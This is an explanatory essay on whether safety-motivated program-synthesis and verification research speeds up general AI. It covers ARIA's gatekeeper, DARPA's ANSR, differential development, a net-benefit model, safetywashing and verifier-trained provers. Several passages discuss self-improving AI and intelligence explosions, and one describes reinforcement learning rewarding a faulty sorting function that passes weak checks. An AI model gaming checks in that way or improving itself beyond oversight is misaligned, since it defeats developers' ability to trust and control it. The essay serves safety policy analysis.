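# Could funding program-synthesis research for AI safety speed up general AI instead?

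## The research bet and the worry about it

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program from examples, a description or a formal requirement. For most of its history, its appeal was convenience, since people would state what they wanted and the machine would write the code. Some researchers and public funders now back it as a bet on safety, because an AI system built from explicit programs might be easier to make safe than a large neural network, which stores what it has learned in billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. The worry is that the same research will help everyone who builds general AI, meaning AI that can take on a wide range of tasks, and will bring powerful systems sooner, before anyone knows how to make them safe. An increase in general AI capability that comes out of research funded for safety is called capability spillover.

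### A program from three examples

Suppose that someone wants to shorten people's names and gives a computer three examples.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace | A. Lovelace |
| Alan Turing | A. Turing |
| Grace Hopper | G. Hopper |

The computer builds programs from seven pieces. Six copy something from the input: the whole text, its first character, its first word, its second word, its last word, or everything after the first space. The seventh writes a full stop and a space. A program is a row of these pieces, and its output is their outputs joined in order. There are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 programs three pieces long, few enough for the computer to run every one on the examples and discard those that get an answer wrong. This is the simplest form of program search, which means generating many candidate programs, testing them, and keeping or varying the best.

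Three of the 343 candidate programs fit all the examples. Each copies the first character and then writes the full stop and space, but they end with different pieces. A longer name helps tell them apart, but a hundred more two-word names would not.

| Last piece of the program | Output for "John von Neumann" |
|---|---|
| Second word | J. von |
| Last word | J. Neumann |
| Everything after the first space | J. von Neumann |

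Anyone who reads the three programs can predict this without running them, which is a good part of their appeal. To check the programs for all names, the user can write a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. For example, it might require that for every input with a space in it, the output ends with everything that followed the first space. Two of the programs fail this test on the name John von Neumann. A two-step proof shows that the third passes for all of the infinitely many possible names with a space. Its last piece copies everything after the first space, and nothing is added after that, so the output always ends as the specification requires.

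Proofs about real software can run to many thousands of steps, and people make mistakes in following them, so they use a proof checker. This is a small trusted program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof, including a proof that code meets its specification. The checker does not have to find the proof, and nobody has to trust the person or program that found it.

The proved program still turns "Mao Zedong" into "M. Zedong". This is a mistake, because the family name comes first in Chinese, but it satisfies the specification. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but no checker can settle whether the specification captures what people wanted.

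Trying every program also quickly stops working as programs get longer. There are about 282 million programs ten pieces long in this toy language, and real programming languages have far more than seven pieces. One remedy is library learning, which finds pieces of code that recur in solved problems and stores them as new building blocks for later ones. Someone who sets the computer several tasks about names will keep seeing the first character followed by a full stop and a space. Once the computer stores that pair as a single piece, the program for Ada Lovelace is only two pieces long and is one of 8 × 8 = 64 candidates, down from 343. If three stored blocks shortened a ten-piece program to five, the search would fall from 282 million candidates to 100,000.

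Another remedy is to guide the search with a neural network. A network trained on earlier tasks can rank the pieces so that the search reaches likely programs early, or it can write whole programs for the computer to test. The result is a neurosymbolic system, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. The term also covers a network that recognises vehicles in a camera image and passes the results to a set of written rules. When the network only proposes programs, bad proposals do little more than waste computing time, because people and checkers can still examine the resulting program.

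### Why explicit programs might be safer

The safety case rests mostly on the limits of testing. Dalrymple (2024) made this argument in *Safeguarded AI* as a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. Developers of a neural network usually test it on a finite set of questions and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. A clean result is only limited evidence of safety, because users will ask other questions. Users also build scaffolds, the ordinary code around an AI model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working, and there are even more possible scaffolds than possible questions. Developers may add red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, but they cannot try everything either and do not know which untried inputs would cause unsafe behaviour.

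Dalrymple instead proposes a guarantee that covers an infinite family of starting conditions and puts an upper limit on the probability of harm. He would obtain it with a "gatekeeper", which relies heavily on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. Some of these models would help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a safety specification in terms of that model. Others would search for a proof that a particular AI system stays within the specification once in use, and a proof checker, itself proved correct, would verify the proof. Developers would also train the controlling network to make such proofs easier to find.

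This is hard because it requires a model of the world. A specification that mentions only a system's inputs and outputs can express some useful properties, but not physical safety. To require that an AI controller never blacks out a city, someone has to describe the electricity grid, and the guarantee is only as good as that description. Dalrymple therefore wants teams of people to audit these models for errors like Mao Zedong's, though it is fair to doubt how many they would catch in a model of an epidemic or a national grid.

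*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) proposes a more direct use of program synthesis. Scientists from companies, governments and universities drew up this research agenda after a meeting in Singapore. Under "guaranteed safety by design" it includes verifiable program synthesis, by which its contributors mean extracting some of the algorithms and knowledge that a network has learned and rewriting them as formally verified code. They call this "a form of capability reduction", provided that the system can turn only part of its knowledge into such code. Their example is a physicist who can write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the procedure by which she recognises her mother. Users would get the steering program without the rest of the network. When scientists met in Singapore again in May 2026, they kept verifiable program synthesis among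 their research areas but acknowledged that such methods are not yet practical for frontier systems.

The phrase "capability reduction" seems right for the narrow programs this research produces, because a program that steers rockets cannot also write phishing emails. But the research also produces a general method for turning what neural networks have learned into fast, reliable, reusable code.

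### DARPA's version of the bet

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds neurosymbolic work, which combines machine learning with symbolic reasoning, under the heading of assurance, meaning evidence that a machine will do what its operators intend. When DARPA (2022) announced its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme, it criticised both approaches. Machine learning from data lacks transparency and robustness, and it needs unsustainable amounts of computing and data. Systems that reason with symbols and written knowledge can offer assurance, but they cope badly with real-world uncertainty. DARPA's *ANSR* page adds that engineers who find a defect in a learned system can do little except retrain it, which may not remove the defect. In an explicit program, they could at least look for the faulty line.

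DARPA counts a system as trustworthy if it withstands disturbances, including hostile ones, behaves predictably with respect to some specification, and is supported by an assurance framework that gathers and analyses evidence about safety and risk. According to DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), the agency chose eight institutions to develop the hybrid algorithms, including Carnegie Mellon University, the University of California, Berkeley, and the research institute SRI International. Four of the eight also work on the assurance methods. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University tests what the others build. The plan has three phases, starting with game environments and ending with a live exercise in which a fully autonomous system carries out an intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance mission. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* page lists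 the institute's own funding as 5.4 million, presumably dollars, which is small compared with a commercial AI budget.

DARPA's programme is not aimed at the dangers of general AI, and DARPA does not claim that it is. It is still instructive because its stated hopes are hard to separate into safety and capability. DARPA expects hybrid algorithms both to provide evidence for assurance and to generalise to new situations. A system that generalised better while needing less data and computing would be better AI, and even a company with no interest in assurance would want it.

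ARIA's programme has the same mixture. In 2024, Dalrymple described its public goal as showing, in at least one narrow field such as balancing electricity grids or optimising clinical trials, that AI with quantitative guarantees could outperform existing operations and be more robust. He had good reason to aim for performance, since few businesses will adopt a safer system that does the job worse. But the gatekeeper also requires AI that is very good at mathematical modelling and finding proofs, and someone has to develop that AI.

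### Faster general AI, and earlier self-improvement

AI systems are software. Programs prepare a neural network's training data, run the training, and do the arithmetic on the chips. Once the network is in use, a program called a scaffold controls which tools it can call. A computer can score many of these programs, for example by their running time, their cost, or the accuracy of the finished network. Program search needs only a candidate program and a score, so a method developed to find safe controllers for power grids may also work, with a different score, on the code that trains the next chatbot.

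AI systems already help to improve the ingredients of AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, mentions one system that designed a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices, and others that help write the code for new AI models or run experiments to improve them. Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic inside a neural network. If a better program for it ran well on real chips, it would make every network cheaper to train and run, whatever its owner's intentions.

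The more ordinary form of the worry is that the research would speed up general AI. Developers elsewhere would read a safety programme's published results or hire its staff, and their models would improve a little earlier. Safety researchers would then have less time. How much less depends on what those developers, who are searching hard themselves, would have found anyway.

The other form concerns self-improving systems, which are AI systems that change their own code, or the process that builds them, so that later versions perform better. Forethought traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses people in all intellectual activities, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Improvements usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out. According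 to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), progress speeds up only if each generation of AI gets better at finding improvements faster than the remaining ones get harder to find. Forethought thinks the empirical evidence suggests that this could happen if AI automated AI research, though not that it will.

Program synthesis is unusually close to this mechanism because its output is code. Even the toy example has a trace of it, since the computer solves some tasks, stores the code that recurs, and then solves the next task faster. That loop is harmless and soon stops producing gains because the search procedure never changes and the tasks are all about names. But if a much stronger system were given its own search procedure as the program to improve, it would fit the description of a self-improving system.

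A funder should treat the two forms of the worry separately because they need different precautions. Faster general AI would come mainly from other people using the research, so the funder can consider what to publish and when. A self-improving system could arise inside the funded project even if nothing is published.

### Differential development

Both forms of the worry are about timing, which is also the concern of differential development. This means advancing risk-reducing technologies ahead of risk-increasing ones, rather than speeding up or slowing down everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in *Existential Risks* in 2002, calling it "differential technological development". He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Bans get broken, and with some technologies a single breach could be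 fatal. But people do have some influence over how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order, so Bostrom recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, this means developing vaccines and sensors before new weapons.

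The same passage is awkward to cite against speeding up AI, because in it Bostrom listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would reduce other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. On that view, capability spillover could even count as a benefit. A funder can't reach a verdict from the principle without first deciding which risks are the large ones and whether a delay would reduce them.

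Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two writers on AI risk, extended the idea from technologies to knowledge. They used the phrase "differential intellectual progress" for giving priority to intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Differential intellectual progress* explains that this matters for AI in particular because building a safe general AI requires knowing how to make it both capable and safe, while building an unsafe one requires only knowing how to make it capable. An advance in capability that everyone can use therefore raises the risk, unless work on safety comes with it. Bostrom had called developments that help attackers and defenders equally "neutral". If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, an advance that helps careful and careless developers equally is not neutral, because the careless ones already had less work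 left to do.

Their argument assumes that knowledge of safety is separate from knowledge of capability, and supporters of program synthesis have some reason to object. If a system consists of readable, checkable code, building it includes part of the safety work. But this objection holds only for developers who adopt the whole design. Others can apply the search method to their neural networks without using the specifications and proofs.

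In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a principle that governments and philanthropic funders could use to set research priorities. They cite climate policy as a precedent, because governments advanced low-emission technologies ahead of dirtier ones. They distinguish risk-increasing technologies from three kinds that reduce risk. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, defensive technologies lower the risk without changing that technology, and substitutes offer similar benefits with less danger.

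Program synthesis could fall under all of these headings. Dalrymple's gatekeeper, which retrains a frontier model until people can verify its behaviour, is a safety technology. Proving that a hospital's software has no exploitable flaws would be defensive, because it protects the hospital from an AI attacker without changing the attacker. A verified program that a company uses in place of a large neural network is a substitute. A search method that makes frontier models cheaper to train increases risk. A grant for "program synthesis" might pay for any of these, so the classification is more useful for judging a particular project than the whole field.

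The principle requires a funder to anticipate, or at least recognise, what a technology will do, and to be able to change when it arrives relative to others, as Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge. They conclude that both are sometimes possible. Many scientists would dispute the second, arguing that if a technology is feasible, somebody will develop it whatever one funder decides. The forum essay *Differential technological development* collects Bostrom's replies from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argues that even if every feasible technology arrives eventually, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and money can affect all of these. He also noticed that researchers hardly ever make the futility argument against an increase in their own funding, though it applies there just as well. If a supporter of program synthesis plays down the spillover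 because others would soon have found the same methods, then others might soon have found the safety results too, and the grant improved safety less than it seemed to.

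## How to weigh safety gained against time lost

To compare the safety gained from a programme with the time lost, a funder has to express both in the same unit, such as the probability of a catastrophe from AI. The programme lowers that probability if the developers of powerful systems adopt the safer approach, and raises it if dangerous systems arrive before people are ready for them. The model below is illustrative. Nobody has measured its inputs, so it cannot settle whether to make a grant, but it shows which inputs matter most and where people who disagree about a grant differ.

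### A model of one grant

The net benefit of a programme is p × r − d × v.

The first product is the safety gained, where p is the chance that developers use the funded approach in systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and r is the amount by which the risk of catastrophe falls if they do. The second product is the risk added by losing time, where d is the number of days by which the programme brings dangerous capability forward, and v is the risk added by each lost day. Both products should include only what the programme changes. If developers would have adopted verified programs without it, the funder cannot count their adoption in p. Similarly, the funder need not count in d any speed-up that would have happened anyway.

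Suppose that p is 2% and r is 10 percentage points, so that the approach would cut, say, a 25% risk of catastrophe to 15%. The expected gain is 0.2 points, or one chance in 500 of averting a catastrophe. Suppose also that each lost year adds 3 points of risk, which is about 0.0082 points a day. Dividing 0.2 by 0.0082 gives about 24 days, so a programme reduces overall risk only if it brings dangerous AI forward by less than that.

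Few people can judge intuitively whether a research programme could bring general AI 24 days closer. It helps to split d into q × g × L, where q is the chance that developers of general AI take up the result, g is the fraction by which it speeds up their progress, and L is the lead time, or how much earlier the result appears because of the programme. If the result makes developers 10% faster, they do 110 days' worth of work in 100 days and gain ten days. They keep gaining only until somebody else would have found the same result. After that, they progress no faster than they would have without the programme, but they keep the days they gained.

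| Uptake (q) | Speed-up (g) | Lead time (L) | Days lost (d) | Net benefit in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 365 days | 1.8 | +0.185 |
| 50% | 10% | 30 days | 1.5 | +0.188 |
| 50% | 10% | 500 days | 25 | −0.005 |

With a year's lead over competitors, a 1% speed-up loses less than two days, and the grant keeps more than nine-tenths of its value. With a 500-day lead, a 10% speed-up eliminates the grant's value. With a one-month lead, the same 10% speed-up loses only a day and a half, so a funder needs to know how close the competition is as well as how useful the result would be.

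A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post by the AI safety company Conjecture, estimated the harm that safety researchers as a whole do through spillover. The commenter assumed that they make up between 1% and 10% of all AI researchers, and that if they ignore spillover when choosing projects, they speed up capabilities a tenth as much as they would by working on capabilities directly. The commenter also assumed that speeding up capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good. Multiplying the three figures puts the harm at between 1% and 10% of the value of the safety work, and the commenter's further corrections reduce it to about 1%.

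The commenter thought the real dispute was over the "tenth as much" figure. Many people in AI safety seem to put it at 100%, or even ten times that for the best safety work. If they are right, spillover would be a major consideration in choosing projects. A tenth is probably too low for program synthesis, because a capabilities team might well have paid for a faster way to write correct code itself.

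### What a lost day costs

The figure of 3 points a year is an assumption. It follows, for example, if the risk of catastrophe is 15% and another year of preparation would remove a fifth of that risk. Both numbers are debatable, and changing them moves the break-even point, which is 73 days at 1 point a year and about a week at 10 points a year. Someone who still held Bostrom's 2002 view on early superintelligence might even make v negative, and then there would be no break-even point.

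The value of a day may also depend on when it falls. According to another comment under the Conjecture post, faster progress now leads to slower progress later, because people have already made the easy improvements and because growth in computing, investment and trained staff takes time regardless. The commenter roughly estimates that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring dangerous systems forward by only half a year. A year close to the danger might also be worth twice as much as a year now, since safety researchers would have more relevant systems to study and governments would be paying more attention. On those numbers, the half year regained later would be worth exactly as much as the year lost now.

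The commenter did not go that far, and thought that faster progress turned from good to bad around GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and was probably harmful on balance in 2023. It is also doubtful that slower progress later would give back half a year. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, replied that in preliminary findings on past advances in AI and other technologies, large advances did not seem to slow later progress. The dataset was small and the researcher claimed no rigorous statistics, so this is weak evidence, but the opposing view rested on no evidence. If half of each day does come back, and days are worth the same whenever they fall, the grant above breaks even at about 49 days of apparent progress instead of 24.

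### Whether a small push grows

Conjecture argues that spillover can matter even if others would soon have done the same work. In its view, AI capabilities grow roughly exponentially until a line of research runs out, so a small push early on could have large effects later. Its post illustrates this with a curve that, after a nudge upwards, reaches the level of a lethal AI well before the original curve does.

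The arithmetic does not support this. If capability doubles every year and a discovery doubles it overnight, capability is twice what it would have been at every later date, and the absolute gap keeps widening. But capability reaches any given level exactly one year early, whether the discovery comes today or in ten years. The time lost is the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. This holds for any growth whose speed depends only on the level already reached. Commenters made this point, and one noticed that the "small" nudge in the graph removed between a third and a half of the remaining time.

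Conjecture's better argument is about money, because investment can change the speed itself. It imagines a discovery that attracts an extra 2 billion dollars of investment in AI, which grows by 20% a year to about 12 billion after ten years. An impressive result could therefore speed up the field long after its lead time had run out, and a funder should add that speedup, in days, to d. A system that rewrites its own code and visibly improves might start an investment boom, though a proof that a grid controller never overloads a power line is unlikely to.

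Conjecture also warns that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher excuses them. This alone proves little, since the safety gains add up too. But when separate groups each estimate their own lead time, they can understate their combined effect. Suppose three safety-funded teams are each a month apart in reaching a result that no company would have reached for another year. Each team can correctly say that its own withdrawal would delay the result by at most a month, yet together they have brought it forward by about a year. Funders who support several teams in the same field should estimate one lead time for all of them.

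### Why p and d tend to rise together

A funder wants a programme with a large p and a small d, but much of what increases one increases the other. Companies will build their most powerful systems out of explicit programs only if the approach performs well and is affordable. If program search becomes that good, they will also want to use it for the software around their neural networks, so uptake and speed-up will both rise.

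Suppose the programme is very successful. The chance that developers use the whole approach in the systems that matter is now 20%, which lowers risk by 2 points. But 90% of developers adopt at least the search method, it makes them 20% faster, and the programme was two years ahead of anyone else. That brings dangerous AI forward by 131 days and adds about 1.1 points of risk, leaving a net benefit of 0.9 points. A funder who combined the 20% chance from this scenario with the 1.8-day speedup from a modest one would claim a net benefit of almost 2 points, more than double the correct figure.

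The outcome is worse if developers adopt the search method without the specifications and proofs. In that case, d is still 131 days, but p falls back to 2%, and the programme adds almost 0.9 points of risk.

The formula needs only an average p and an average d, so the calculation still works if they rise together. The estimates can still be skewed, because people tend to imagine the research succeeding when they think about safety and remaining obscure when they think about spillover. The remedy is to estimate both numbers for the same imagined future, repeat this for several futures, and then average the results.

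### Why a small budget does not limit the time lost

A programme that spends a ten-thousandth of what companies spend on AI could still speed up AI by more than a ten-thousandth, because a company can copy a published algorithm for almost nothing and run it on all of its own chips. The budget therefore doesn't cap d. The speed-up depends on how good the idea is and how much computing other people apply to it, while the funder's budget mainly affects the odds of having the idea.

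Those odds are usually low. One commenter on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a January 2023 interview with OpenAI's chief executive, guessed that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored spillover completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even an extra tenth working directly on capabilities might add only 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and much of the progress comes from computing power. This is a reasonable starting point for an average project, but research results are very uneven, and a rare success can account for much of the expected harm. A 1% chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by six months adds 1.8 days to d, as much as the modest case in the table.

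The most debated example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped pioneer it as a way to make AI do what people want, and it became part of what made ChatGPT pleasant to use. Paul Christiano, one of those pioneers, wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that its commercial importance was small at the time. He argued that developers could do nearly as well by training models to imitate good examples, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would have developed it anyway. In the terms of the model, he thought both the speed-up and the lead time were small.

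A commenter on the same essay disagreed sharply, arguing that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of research investment, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Both positions are guesses, and the larger one attributes a whole product's effect to a single training method. Altman said in the interview that customers could use the underlying model through OpenAI's programming interface for about ten months before ChatGPT came out, but nobody else had built the chatbot he expected. The free public chatbot caused the excitement, which suggests that OpenAI's decision to release it mattered at least as much as the research behind it.

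That does not make the research harmless. If RLHF was necessary but not sufficient for ChatGPT, the size of the spillover depended on a commercial decision that the original researchers did not control. A small program-synthesis effort could end up in the same position.

### The strict criterion

Since every number in the model is open to dispute, a funder may prefer a rule that doesn't depend on most of them. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose such a rule in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They argue that safety research should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, and that researchers should demonstrate the improvement with measurements. Their examples of general capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning, and sequential decision-making.

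Hendrycks and Mazeika compare two possible improvements to an existing model. One raises its score on a measure of safety and leaves its capabilities score unchanged, while the other raises both. It is unclear whether the second improvement makes the model safer overall, because a more intelligent system can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage, through its own actions or through misuse. They call the added capability a "capabilities externality". They object to it because its effects on safety are mixed and many other people already work on capabilities, not because they think capability is bad in itself. They therefore argue that safety researchers should aim for improvements that ordinary progress would not have brought.

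Under this rule, researchers measure how much their method improves the safety goal and whether it can also raise scores that go along with general capability, such as accuracy in recognising photographs. The worked example is anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, even without any safety work. A method makes a distinct contribution to safety only if it detects anomalies better than expected from the classifier's accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika show that some methods do. More cautious researchers can look for methods with almost no effect on capability.

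This test gives different results for different kinds of program-synthesis research. Suppose a system receives 100 tasks, solves 60, and returns wrong programs for another 10 because they happened to pass its tests. A better checker that catches nine of those wrong programs improves safety, while the number of solved tasks stays at 60. A faster search that raises that number to 80 increases capability, even if the share of wrong programs also falls. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend a similar separation for truthfulness. They divide it into accuracy, which is a capability, and calibration and honesty, which safety researchers could work on instead. A calibrated model is as confident as it should be, and an honest model asserts only what it takes to be true.

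A funder who followed this advice would pay for checkers, specifications and ways to audit them, and leave faster search to industry. Hendrycks and Mazeika defend this division of labour against researchers who say they must advance capabilities to study the dangers of advanced systems. They reply that researchers can already study many neglected safety problems, that general capabilities are not neglected, and that safety researchers can wait for others to develop the capabilities and then use them. They are also unpersuaded by teams who want to race ahead because they trust their own motives. A team can rarely count on keeping a large lead, they argue, and the same money might reduce risk more if it were spent on safety research.

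The advice is sound when the parts can be separated, as they often can in program synthesis. They are harder to separate in Dalrymple's gatekeeper, because a checker is useless until some system can find proofs for it to check. A funder can wait for companies to build that system, but the safety programme would then depend on their timetable.

### A correlation test for safety benchmarks

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Hendrycks, Mazeika and others later applied the same reasoning to the benchmarks that safety researchers use. They took the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores to one number, the weighted combination that best accounts for the differences between models. They treated this number as the model's general capability and calculated how closely the ranking of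 models by capability matched their ranking on a particular safety benchmark.

When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general capability, developers can improve their score just by making a more capable model. They could then present ordinary progress as progress in safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". Ren and colleagues found this high correlation in many safety benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness. Other benchmarks were only weakly correlated with capability, and on a test for knowledge useful in making weapons, more capable models did worse because they knew more.

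This test is a good way to find out whether a benchmark measures anything beyond capability, but it is less useful for choosing research programmes. It needs a large set of finished models to compare, and a programme that has not begun has none. It also concerns how capability affects a safety score, whereas a funder wants to know how the safety research will affect capability. For example, even if the share of programs with a valid proof had no correlation with general capability across today's models, researchers might raise that share by inventing a search method that every AI company then adopted.

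The opposite error is also possible. More capable models are probably better at finding proofs, so a benchmark of proof-finding would correlate strongly with capability and look like a poor measure of safety, even though a gatekeeper may need that skill. Whether the skill is worth funding depends on when companies would have developed it anyway, which a correlation between existing models doesn't show. The measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend are more useful for this question because researchers can make them on a new method. But they capture only the effect on the systems tested, and another team may find a different use for the method several years later.

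### The case against avoiding all spillover

Altman said in his interview that capabilities and alignment (getting an AI system to do what its developers intend) are "almost the same thing", though people talk as if they were independent. He said that progress in deep learning had made systems safer and that work on safety had made them more capable.

One reader of the interview replied that Altman's conclusion does not follow if the danger comes from AI systems that pursue harmful aims. The risk then depends on how safe a system is when it reaches a given level of capability. Today's weaker systems were never going to take over the world, so making them stronger sooner does not remove that danger. But the same reader thought it would be a serious mistake for safety researchers to avoid everything that makes AI more useful, judging that the loss of realistic approaches to safety would far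 outweigh the small delays gained.

A defender of the strict criterion answered that no such sacrifice was necessary, because most work on resisting adversarial inputs, finding hidden backdoors, detecting anomalies and making models transparent does not raise models' general capability. The first commenter doubted this, arguing that unreliability and confident false statements were among the main obstacles to selling AI products, and that any research that removed them would bring more customers and investment.

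Part of this disagreement is about definitions. The defender counted only improvements in general intelligence, such as better reasoning and planning, while the other commenter also counted commercial value. Program synthesis researchers have to consider both. A proof that generated code meets its specification doesn't make a model more intelligent, but it may persuade a bank or an airline to use that model's code. Such sales pay for more AI research. They also reward companies for doing safety work, and a rule against every commercially useful safety method would leave only methods that no company has a reason to adopt. In the model, that rule would keep d low by keeping p low too.

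The two sides also disagreed about ratios. To one commenter, ten units of safety with one unit of capability seemed better than one unit of safety with none, even though the second has the better ratio. The commenter preferred to subtract the harm of acceleration from the benefit of the safety work, as the net-benefit formula does. A project that gains 0.02 points of safety and loses no time satisfies the strictest rule, but the modest programme in the table is worth nine times as much despite its spillover.

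The defender accepted that the balance of safety and capability ultimately matters, but argued that researchers should not try to calculate it case by case. They are uncertain about the effects, compete with one another, and have strong incentives to conclude that their favourite project is worth the risk. A simple policy of minimising spillover might therefore lead to better decisions than trying to find the best trade-off. Conjecture similarly argues that a merely plausible justification for capabilities work should not be enough, because the work brings money and prestige and one group can go ahead without anyone else's consent.

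This is a good reason to distrust a funder's own values for q, g and L, and to have someone with no stake in the grant estimate them. It is a weaker reason to refuse all spillover, because avoiding it can greatly hinder safety research. The commenter who estimated the harm from safety research as a whole also estimated the effect of safety researchers giving up 30% of their possible topics. They would crowd into the remaining topics and run into diminishing returns, so the damage would be at least two to four times worse than from a general 30% reduction in output.

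### Advancing capabilities on purpose

Some people argue that safety researchers should advance certain capabilities deliberately, not just as a side effect of their work. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), for example, Christiano argued that AI agents that work through a task in steps people can read are a comparatively safe way to build powerful AI, and that improving them is better than relying on ever larger networks whose reasoning nobody can follow. Supporters of program synthesis could make a similar argument for explicit code.

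Others start from the hope that AI will do much of the safety research itself. Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, argued in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) that AI systems which produce plausible but mistaken research could badly mislead safety researchers. Making the systems less sloppy might then be worthwhile even if it also made them more capable. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends speeding up particular applications, such as tools that help people forecast and coordinate, so that they are ready before the most serious dangers arrive.

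The difficulty with all such plans is that the bottlenecks in alignment are often bottlenecks in capabilities too. Today's systems are unreliable at untidy conceptual questions and at tasks where nobody can check the answer against a known truth. Those failings make them poor at both safety research and designing the next AI system. Narrow improvements also tend to spread. Asking a model to think step by step began as a simple trick for getting better answers, and it helped inspire the training of today's reasoning models. Faster AI also doesn't help with everything that reduces risk. Negotiating an international agreement or building the means to verify it takes time, and faster AI progress leaves less time for such work.

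Program synthesis avoids only one of these problems. Researchers can check its answers by running tests on a program or a proof checker on a proof. That makes the research easier to measure and also more attractive to companies. If many companies are already working on the same problems, the lead time will be short and the programme will bring general AI forward by few days, though it may add little to safety for the same reason.

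Advocates sometimes claim that this research is promising because the big laboratories neglect it, and also that it could hardly speed those laboratories up because they have already found all the easy improvements. Both claims can be true only if the research helps safety in a way that doesn't carry over to capabilities. That is believable for a better specification audit but not for a better search algorithm. A funder who expects large gains from better search algorithms because companies have overlooked them should also include a long lead time in the estimate of d.

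## Proof checkers and specifications as training material for general models

Proof checkers and specifications can together grade a model's work automatically, and AI companies train their general models on work that a computer can grade. A funder who followed the strict criterion, and so paid for checkers and specifications but left faster search to industry, would therefore still be funding something industry can use.

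Suppose a safety programme publishes a thousand specifications, worked proofs for some of them, and a fast proof checker. An AI laboratory has its model attempt each specification many times, writing a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The checker accepts or rejects each attempt, and the laboratory uses reinforcement learning to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Nobody has to read the attempts, so the laboratory can repeat this process millions of times. If the model gets better only at writing proofs, the safety programme gains a better prover that the laboratory paid to train. If it gets better at reasoning in general, the programme has helped powerful AI arrive sooner.

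### Marking a sorting function

A model asked to write a function that puts a list of numbers in ascending order might write one that also drops repeated numbers. The function would pass every test without a repeat, but it would turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. A test with a repeated number would catch this mistake, but other mistakes could still get through. There are 100 billion billion lists of ten whole numbers between 0 and 99, so testing them all at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years.

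A specification for sorting needs two clauses. Each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it, and every number must appear in the output exactly as often as in the input. The faulty function breaks the second clause. A correct function can return an empty list unchanged. For any other list, it can set the first number aside, sort the rest the same way, and insert the number just before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none.

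The proof starts with the empty list, which has nothing out of order and nothing missing. It then shows that if the function correctly sorts every list of n numbers, it also correctly sorts every list of n + 1. Given n + 1 numbers, the function sets one aside and, by assumption, sorts the other n correctly. It then inserts the number it set aside after all the smaller numbers and before all those at least as large, so the result is in order. No number has been lost or added. Since the function handles length zero, it also handles length one, then length two, and so on for every length.

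A checker can confirm this argument in a moment, and the result holds for every list, though no computer could test them all. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever passes the check, so a model that earns its reward with the function that drops repeats becomes more likely to write functions like it.

### AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2

Two of the best-known systems trained this way work on mathematics, where the theorem to prove takes the place of the specification. Both write proofs in Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker.

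Google DeepMind's AlphaProof automatically translated 80 million mathematical statements into formal ones, then learned to prove them by reinforcement learning, according to a press release on the team's November 2025 article in *Nature* (Nature Asia, 2025). At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems (Google DeepMind, 2024). That score was equivalent to a silver medal, although reaching it took several days of computation (Science Media Centre Spain, *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, 2025). The researchers acknowledged that AlphaProof had limitations on other kinds of difficult problem (Nature Asia, 2025).

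*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek that relied more on a general model. DeepSeek's general language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote a plan for each proof in ordinary language and turned it into a Lean outline with gaps. A model about a hundredth of its size tried to fill the gaps. When it filled them all, the researchers joined the pieces into a complete proof and attached DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. They trained the final model on a few hundred of these examples before reinforcement learning, in which a proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not.

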